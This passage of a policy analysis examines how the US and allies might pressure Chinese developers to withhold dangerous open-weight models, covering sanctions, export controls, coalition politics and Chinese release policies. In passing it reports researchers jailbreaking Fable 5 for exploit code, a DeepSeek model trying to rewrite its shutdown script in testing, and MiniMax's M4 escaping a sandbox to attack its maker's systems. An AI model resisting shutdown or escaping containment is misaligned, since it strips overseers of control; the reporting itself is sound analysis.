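Threats can discourage the use of Chinese models even if Bessent never carries them out. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites an Axios source who described a slow campaign of procurement rules, sanctions threats and public pressure on American users. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk to make regulated companies back off. Such pressure could drive away some of Moonshot's American customers, but it gives the company no particular reason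 to withhold its next model.

### Punishing a developer or making it an offer

Bessent's threat concerns how a developer trained its model. A company could avoid the penalty by not distilling Claude and still publish a model that can break into corporate networks. A company that has already distilled Claude would still face the penalty even if it kept its next model closed. If the coalition wants fewer dangerous releases, it has to base its penalties on whether companies release dangerous models.

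Treasury could offer relief by promising not to restrict Moonshot's investors or payments as long as the company submits each new model to CAISI or AISI for testing before publication and keeps the weights private if the model fails. Unlike a punishment for distillation, this would give Moonshot something to lose every time it considered a release.

Washington made a broadly similar bargain with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American parts for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and the company halted its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion, agreed to replace its board and accepted outside compliance monitors. ZTE also put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again.

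An escrow account would suit open weights quite well. A developer that published a model after it failed the test would automatically forfeit its deposit, so the allies would not have to agree on a new sanction while the weights were spreading. But ZTE accepted harsh terms because it could not make its products without American parts. Moonshot can find Chinese investors, so it would probably accept only mild terms or ask for something more valuable in return, such as chips.

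Zhipu would be a harder case. It is on the Entity List because of alleged military ties, and the House committee's report has an annex on the company's links to the Chinese army's cyber force. Removing it from the list in return for withholding a few models would mean overlooking those ties, which would infuriate many in Congress. A single department could also block the removal, because the officials who run the list can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The House bill's public list of attackers could cause a similar problem if a company stayed on it for years after changing its behaviour.

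Relief could also encourage blackmail, since a developer might train a dangerous model and threaten to publish it unless the coalition makes concessions. The coalition could reduce this temptation by offering every developer the same terms in advance and refusing to improve them for anyone who makes threats.

### Where financial pressure runs out

Sanctions fail more often than they work. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors, rates about a third of the episodes it covers as at least partly successful, rising to about half when the aim was a modest change of policy. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. These studies mostly concern governments, and they can miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. Still, they suggest that a narrow demand, such as withholding one model that failed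 a test, is more likely to succeed than asking Chinese companies to give up open weights.

The most obvious obstacle is that Chinese capital could replace foreign investment. Early in 2025 Beijing set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and DeepSeek's funding round shows that private Chinese investors can supply even more. If sanctions drove out foreign shareholders, the state might own more of each developer. Beijing would then have more control over releases, which would help the coalition only if Beijing also wanted fewer releases.

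Gulf investors could fill part of any remaining funding gap. A venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco invested in Zhipu in 2024, before the blacklisting. Washington has some influence over Gulf investors, because they want American chips and would not risk their access to dollars for a small stake in a startup. They would have much less reason to give up an investment that broke no American rule.

Hong Kong's government enforces only United Nations sanctions, but the city's banks need dollars too. Threats against banks have worked before. In December 2023 Washington threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks began turning away Russian customers. Chinese exports to Russia fell the following spring. Beijing might let its banks turn away Russian customers to protect the banks, but it would probably resist if they had to drop DeepSeek.

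China can retaliate. The day after the MiraclePlus sanctions, its commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026)). China also has its own sanctions list, which WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) says it has used cautiously. Most of the listed companies are defence firms that sell no civilian goods in China, and Beijing added 39 names in 2025, down from 113 in 2024. Freezing a Chinese national champion's assets would provoke Beijing much more than the MiraclePlus sanctions did, and it could respond by targeting companies that have business in China to lose, such as American banks and chipmakers.

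A developer could also sue. In 2021 Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block an investment ban triggered by its inclusion on an earlier Pentagon list. The Pentagon had cited Xiaomi's work on AI and 5G and an award its founder received from the Chinese government. The judge found this evidence far too weak, and the Pentagon soon dropped Xiaomi from the list. The government has done better since then, and in 2025 a judge upheld its decisions on the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai.

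Moonshot would have a stronger case if Washington punished it simply for publishing a capable model. The existing lists deal mainly with military ties, theft and threats to national security, and none mentions publishing weights. The president could declare an emergency and order a freeze for publishing weights, but Moonshot's lawyers would invoke the exemption for informational materials.

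## Whether allied governments would act together

The United States could freeze Moonshot's dollar accounts on its own. Most other kinds of pressure also depend on companies in allied or neutral countries, whose governments would have to help or at least not interfere.

The United States has the strongest position. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds outside China. But Nvidia owns no chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes its accelerators, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory they use. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them, and gets much of its other equipment and chemicals from Japan. The EU controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Gulf states have data centres, and the Gulf states also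 have a lot of money to invest.

| Kind of pressure | Governments that matter most | Absence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | Taiwan |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Netherlands or Japan |
| Rented chips for training | United States, Japan, South-East Asian and Gulf states | Any country with thousands of advanced chips and weak checks |
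| Hosting finished models | United States, EU, Singapore | Almost any country, since a dozen accelerators are enough |
| Access to customers | United States, EU | EU, for developers with few American customers |
| Investment | United States, EU, Gulf states | None, because Chinese investors can already replace foreign ones |

Taiwan would probably join, since TSMC complied when Washington cut off Huawei's chip supply. Controls on chipmaking equipment are more fragile. Dutch controls would be much less effective if Japan did not match them, because Chinese factories rely on an older type of lithography machine that Japan's Nikon also makes.

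The closest thing to a coalition so far is Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the EU, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the UAE among the group's members in June. Taiwan has only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The November rule on rented chips requires licences for most shipments to five countries, and only one of them, Singapore, was listed as a member in June.

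On 15 November ten governments signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, Britain and the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the EU are not among them. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. The declaration also deals with illicit transfers of technology, and it is not illicit for a developer to upload its own weights.

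### The order of 12 June 2026

The biggest obstacle to a coalition is how Washington treated its own allies. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According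 to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), Washington had previously used export controls against chips but never against a model itself.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners a capability they could also get from a Chinese model.

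Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards) and computing power for joint research.

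Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That offered little reassurance to anyone whose interests might differ. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, and that government concerns also forced OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

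### Évian and after

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He urged the United States to share the technology and promised more money for French AI in case it refused.

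G7 leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, three diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, Arab News, 2026). *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to share data and impartial evaluations of AI models and to work on common standards for assessing them. That agreement could one day support a joint rule on open weights. At Évian, however, the leaders focused on access to closed American models, and the most capable open models come from a country outside the G7.

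Allied governments kept asking for access over the summer. The issue came up again around the NATO summit in Ankara in July, though mostly outside the formal sessions, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed." A European Commission spokesman said the EU wanted access to Mythos but would not negotiate over its own laws.

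The EU's requests to the United States have achieved little. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington in June to sign the Pax Silica declaration. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and that he did not get it. By October, the United States had further tightened its controls on frontier models.

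Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger, and argues that the administration panicked over a jailbreak and used the only tool it had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies, on this view, would find less self-destructive ways to do it. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but a bank in Frankfurt that depends on Fable 5 has to plan for losing it whatever the reason.

### Why downloadable models look safer

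After the June order, the fact that downloaded weights can't be withdrawn became a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware, anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the order, but a model of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the timing was probably luck.

Singapore and the UAE were already building on Chinese open models more than six months before the order. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that builds the Sea-Lion models for South-East Asian languages, had used American open models as a base and added a version built on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. The UAE's K2-Think, from September 2025, also builds on Qwen. Fear of the order cannot explain either choice, and language coverage and quality probably mattered more. Both governments now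 have something to lose from a broad ban on Chinese models, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration.

A targeted restriction might not trouble them. Each of these models started from a version of Qwen with about 32 billion parameters, which would fall far below a threshold set near K3.1 Pro. Washington would have to convince Singapore that the threshold would stay there.

Sakana, Japan's leading AI laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model after the order as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Sakana evidently thinks its customers worry about US export controls, though the slogan is not evidence of sales.

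France wants Mistral to be its domestic AI supplier, and its defence ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 to use the company's models. Mistral's largest shareholder is ASML, which bought about 11% of the company in 2025. Mistral's open models are too weak for a targeted restriction to affect them today. If the money Macron promised made them much better, the restriction would stop Mistral from publishing its best models. France might prefer to settle the terms, or veto them, before that happens.

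Usage figures also support this. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily and care a great deal about price, so governments and hospitals may behave differently.

Relying on Chinese weights also creates dependence. Lawfare compares them to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is a little harsh, since a downloaded model keeps working without its maker while a phone network may not, but users have no right to the model's next version. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) discussed this problem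 in an October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, after Beijing announced draft export controls that suggested a possible turn away from open-weight models. Chinese export controls could then restrict a country that had chosen Qwen to escape American ones.

### The precedent of chipmaking equipment

Allies have already given up sales to China at Washington's request, and the best example is lithography. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship its most advanced machines to China, and it has not allowed those sales since.

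The United States took the next step alone. On 7 October 2022 it restricted a wider range of chipmaking equipment, and American toolmakers lost orders that Japanese and Dutch companies could still accept. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed on 1 September, almost 11 months after the American rule.

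Chinese companies used the time to buy ASML machines. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because other customers postponed orders. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a surprisingly advanced chip, which China's SMIC had made on older ASML machines. The Dutch rule also did not cover some capable machines. Washington restricted two of these in October 2023, but the Dutch government did not require its own licenses for them until September 2024.

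The controls still achieved a good deal, since Chinese factories cannot yet make the best AI chips in large numbers. The controls worked despite a delay of 11 months because a factory needs new machines, spare parts and servicing for years. A coalition on open weights would have to act faster. Moonshot published K3 and K3.1 Pro less than four months apart, so a single developer could release two or three dangerous models in 11 months.

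The equipment controls also suggest what allies will accept. Each government kept its own licensing decisions, and ASML could still sell older machines. The MATCH Act would take away much of that freedom. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica in June on a trip he made mainly to argue against the act. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica only after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls.

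CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, lasted much longer, from 1949 to 1994. It had no treaty and decided unanimously. Its members cooperated partly because they feared the Soviet Union and partly because Washington could threaten to cut their aid. But in the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from Norway's Kongsberg. When President Reagan tried in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed the companies, and Reagan gave up within five months. The MATCH Act would again try to stop a foreign company's sales, and that company is more important than any of the pipeline's suppliers.

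### What could hold a coalition together

Joint testing is the easiest place to start. The United States and nine other governments share testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Just Security proposes adding standing joint assessments among close partners, and also involving evaluators from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. A ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to allies, but a minister can defend a restriction at home if their own institute helped test the model.

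The British and American assessment of K3 shows that two institutes can test a model together in days. It also helps if more than one institute can publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. A partner with the same results could have pressed for publication.

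Joint testing does not commit governments to act together on the results. Two governments can agree that a model completes a simulated network attack three times in ten but disagree about whether that rate is too high. The American definition of a "covered frontier model" depends on classified benchmarks, which Washington is unlikely to share with every member, so the coalition would need a separate set of benchmarks that all of its institutes could run.

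Guaranteed access to closed models would address the grievance from June. Reiners argues that Washington should offer it, and the trusted-partner plan from Évian could provide it. The guarantee would need specific terms to be worth much. Washington could promise 30 days' notice before any cut-off, except during an active attack, and promise to restore access for allied and American customers at the same time. A future president could break such an agreement, though approval by Congress would make that harder. The coalition could also withhold guaranteed access from governments that stayed out, and it otherwise has nothing to withhold from them. Guaranteed access would not help customers who choose Kimi for its low price.

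Money is a harder problem, because the costs of a restriction fall unevenly. The MATCH Act threatens about a fifth of ASML's revenue, or more than €6 billion at 2025 sales. The State Department has announced a $250 million Pax Silica fund, less than a twentieth as much, for minerals, manufacturing and supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the fund Congress had provided. Washington currently offers the Dutch almost nothing to offset the sales ASML could lose.

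The coalition could also supply open models that have passed its tests. This would partly answer the common objection, repeated in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), that American restrictions would give other countries the lead in open models. The coalition could start with Amazon's Ergo, Reflection AI's Beam and Mistral's models, and member governments could pay to adapt them to Malay or Arabic.

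Allied governments could even train a new model. A final run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what K3 may have needed, would take about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, or $14 million at $5 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would make the total many times higher, but a group of rich countries could afford it. However, a model good enough to draw users away from K3.1 Pro might fail the coalition's own test. Allied models could still compete in languages, reliability and ordinary office work, where dangerous hacking skill is no advantage.

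Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes much further, proposing that the United States and its allies run a public-private partnership that trains frontier models at heavily secured sites. The governments would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it worked, bring in the remaining separate projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips.

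Belfield relies on chip access as the incentive throughout, with good reason. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 each. A country such as Malaysia, which wants data centres with Nvidia chips, would have a strong reason to join. Allies with a stake in the joint project would also worry less about losing access to its models.

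For open weights, however, the hardest part of the proposal is reaching agreements with adversaries, which is the final phase of a plan that Belfield thinks may take years or decades. Moonshot could publish many models in the meantime. K3 also came from a start-up, whereas Belfield assumes that frontier training will soon cost more than any start-up can raise, so that governments need to watch only five to ten giant companies.

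### The case that allies will refuse

Many observers doubt that allied governments would join Washington in restricting open weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that every government learned from the June order that relying on American AI is itself a risk, and that the rational response is to look elsewhere. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match American or Chinese AI individually but can keep some freedom of choice by acting together. The EU and Canada are already looking for alternatives to American technology. If a group of middle powers built and published strong models of its own, the coalition would have one more developer to persuade.

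Even the mild commitments of Pax Silica have drawn objections in Europe. French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase from Euronews that Tao (2026) repeated in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, published in China's state-run Global Times. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that in November EU countries objected to the planned wider pact because of its vague definitions, its language about superintelligence and the threat to their freedom to regulate. The pact was signed three days later without the EU.

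The US government has also been urging other countries to favour growth over strict AI rules, and in June it persuaded nearly three dozen of them to sign a declaration to that effect, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports. Asking the same governments to start blocking model releases would be awkward.

Distrust has not stopped cooperation altogether. The Netherlands and the European Commission signed up to Pax Silica while the ban on Fable 5 was still in force. European leaders have also become much warier of Beijing, and France and Germany want a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods. But signing a declaration required little of the EU. A restriction on open weights would mean lost sales for some members and the loss of cheap software for others, and Washington would be asking for these sacrifices despite its own poor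 record of making them. Reiners points out that Washington loosened its controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 so that Huawei would not take the market. A Dutch minister under pressure to give up ASML's Chinese customers can make the same argument.

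## Whether Beijing and Chinese developers would limit their own releases

A coalition would need far less leverage over Moonshot if Beijing also wanted the company to keep dangerous models private. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. Officials must therefore have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable risks. Since October they have been consulting on export rules that could give them more control over later models.

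### Why some developers publish and others don't

Foreign customers who distrust a Chinese company can still run its open-weight models on their own machines. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, as saying that the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API." Li also said that DeepSeek's R1 had changed the minds of Zhipu's managers by showing how famous a free model could make a company that also sells API access.

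Outsiders also improve published models. Developers have posted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. Most are probably small adjustments that few people use, but Alibaba can copy the good ideas without paying for the experiments.

The shortage of computing power gives developers another reason to publish, since foreign hosts can serve an open-weight model on their own chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. That is several times the lag that AISI measures in hacking skills. Liang may have meant something broader than test scores, and he had a reason to stress his company's needs to investors.

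Larger companies need these benefits less. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. Both companies run their own large clouds, so they depend less on foreign hosts than Moonshot does. DeepSeek's $15 billion funding round could also make openness less attractive to it. Some developers may therefore close their best models without any order from Beijing, but a single startup that needs attention could keep a strong open-weight model available.

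### Why Beijing has backed open weights

Open weights help Chinese chipmakers, whose engineers can adapt their products to a leading model without its developer's permission. Liang says that Chinese products are "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. But it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

Beijing also wants Chinese ministries, banks and the army to have models that they can run offline on classified data and that no foreign supplier can cut off. One Chinese scholar calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty."

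Neither benefit requires releasing the weights publicly. DeepSeek could share them privately with Huawei, and Beijing could order the company to give them to the army.

Foreign influence is a better explanation for worldwide release. In July, 29 countries signed up in Shanghai as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up to lend money, but with access to models as the main benefit instead of loans. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept Chinese technical standards, and calls this "using technology to carry rules."

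Beijing could keep much of this influence under a targeted restriction. A health ministry that wants a model in its own language does not need one that can break into a corporate network. Beijing would lose some prestige if its companies stopped openly releasing their best models, but it could still offer poorer countries models that are good enough for most purposes.

In his speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" in his first point and called for security and controllability in his second. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

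Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because Chinese users already face identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has better models. The engineer overlooks criminals, who could run K3 on a dozen accelerators. A gang that uses K3.1 Pro against small American companies can use it against small Chinese ones at the same cost.

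### The move towards control

Chinese legal scholars have proposed "tiered governance", with stricter rules for more sensitive models. At a roundtable convened in May by a court under the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would not normally be allowed to publish technology central to national security.

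Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. The weapons risk is close to what Amodei fears. The criterion on computer flaws, read literally, would cover almost every good coding model, so it would need a threshold.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Ministry had been leading closed-door talks since June, with the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu taking part. They discussed limits on foreign access to both open and closed models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China. According to Reuters reporting cited by Cheung and Wang, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of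 AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting chip companies too. ByteDance's presence also suggests that officials were considering more than open weights, since the company keeps its leading models closed. Officials seem to have worried at least as much about losing Chinese technology as about helping foreign criminals.

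### What Announcement No. 48 covers

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

The main text of the Commerce Ministry's proposal, Announcement No. 48 (2026), gives no threshold for models and leaves the technical scope to an annex. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. There is much less evidence for a second threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which appears in neither the main text nor the ministry's published answers to questions.

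K3 would probably fall outside the controls if a model had to exceed both thresholds. Its 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the reported parameter threshold, but it probably took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a prohibited one. But the rules are least strict for open-source releases. A ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) said these would get automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they applied.

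| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | No control |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Licence needed |
| API, website or app | No control |

Moonshot would therefore face more scrutiny for installing its next model for one customer in Jakarta than for giving the weights to everyone. The Biden administration's export rule also treated open releases more leniently. In Beijing's case, the exemption for open releases looks deliberate, because the ministry says it wants to support open-source AI.

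The draft could still give officials a way to block a dangerous release. It would ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology for finding vulnerabilities with AI. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ban also covers models trained on China's "core data" and some high-performance agents for defence and critical infrastructure. If officials decided that a general model like K3.1 Pro contained the prohibited malicious-code technology, an automatic licence might not be available. The ministry's published answers don't address that case.

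### Registration and the current status

The announcement immediately required companies to register before exporting a listed technology, a rule that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies if they transfer the technology's ownership, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list.

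By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the announcement describes only a registration, which is not evidence that officials tested either company's models or judged them safe.

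Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries appear not to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty continues and the licensing rules remain a proposal. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement, and Beijing did not stop it. This is the best recent evidence of what officials will tolerate, although they may not have known then how good the model was at hacking.

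### The limits that developers set themselves

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December. The 12-page document commits the company to open weights but requires separate approvals for online services and downloads, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

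Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish with the filters that protect its online service removed. A recent outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, shows why this is necessary. In that evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

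In each area of risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the best open-weight model and with leading closed models:

| Level | Capability | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | DeepSeek also checks it against red lines, applies strict safeguards and gets its ethics committee's approval |
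| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | The committee approves it and the remaining risk is below the red line by a documented margin |

DeepSeek can delay the release of an L3 model, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability if the risk is too high, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The drawback of judging each release by its marginal risk is that a model's level can change when competitors release new models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 82 is L3. If a rival later publishes a model that scores 85, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is just as useful to an attacker as before.

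L3, the strictest level, may also rarely apply. A DeepSeek model that stayed several months behind the closed frontier in every area of risk would never reach it, however dangerous the model was.

The red lines could solve this problem if they stay fixed. DeepSeek's policy refers to categories from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But the company records its safety margins internally, and its ethics committee has at least seven members from its own teams, with outside experts added only when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. An outside laboratory should at least repeat the tests before an L2 or L3 release.

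MiniMax has restricted certain capabilities in the public version of M4, its new 2.7-trillion-parameter model, and will offer them only to a limited number of research institutions in China, the state-run Global Times reports (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). During testing, M4 broke published encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and found serious new flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined several flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

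MiniMax has not ruled out that someone who downloads M4 could restore what the company removed. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's training had only a modest effect. If MiniMax only trained M4 to refuse certain requests, fine-tuning could probably reverse that training.

Ma also reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have announced new safety restrictions, and that some companies are delaying releasing weights. A delay helps defenders only if someone uses the time to test the model or fix the flaws it can exploit.

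### Safety measures and export controls

Some Chinese limits on releases would reduce danger for everyone, while others mainly keep valuable technology from foreigners. Looking at who loses access is a simple way to tell them apart.

Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities affected every user, in China and abroad. DeepSeek's rules would likewise keep a dangerous model from Chinese users as well as foreign ones. Both measures serve an interest that other countries share. MiniMax's arrangement benefits everyone by keeping risky abilities from criminals, but it also gives selected Chinese institutions tools that their foreign counterparts cannot get. American companies have made similar arrangements, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

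The October draft seems aimed more at protecting Chinese technology than at safety. It does not address domestic use, and it would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier terms for some exports. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for guarding China's lead but not for a safety rule.

The ministry does warn that malicious-code technology in the hands of non-state groups could harm both China and other countries, and it calls for cooperation against the proliferation of AI and loss of control over it. A coalition could cite these statements when proposing a joint limit to Beijing. But it should not count the draft as Chinese restraint on open weights while new releases get automatic licences.

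The two motives could also lead to the same result. If Chinese models caught up with the American frontier, publishing them would give the Pentagon China's best technology. Beijing might then close them to protect its lead, and the public lag would grow even though officials had no interest in helping Washington.

### What the presidents agreed in September

Caixin reported that around the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, cut tariffs reciprocally, and add flights. Ma describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. It appears to have produced no commitment on open weights by early December.

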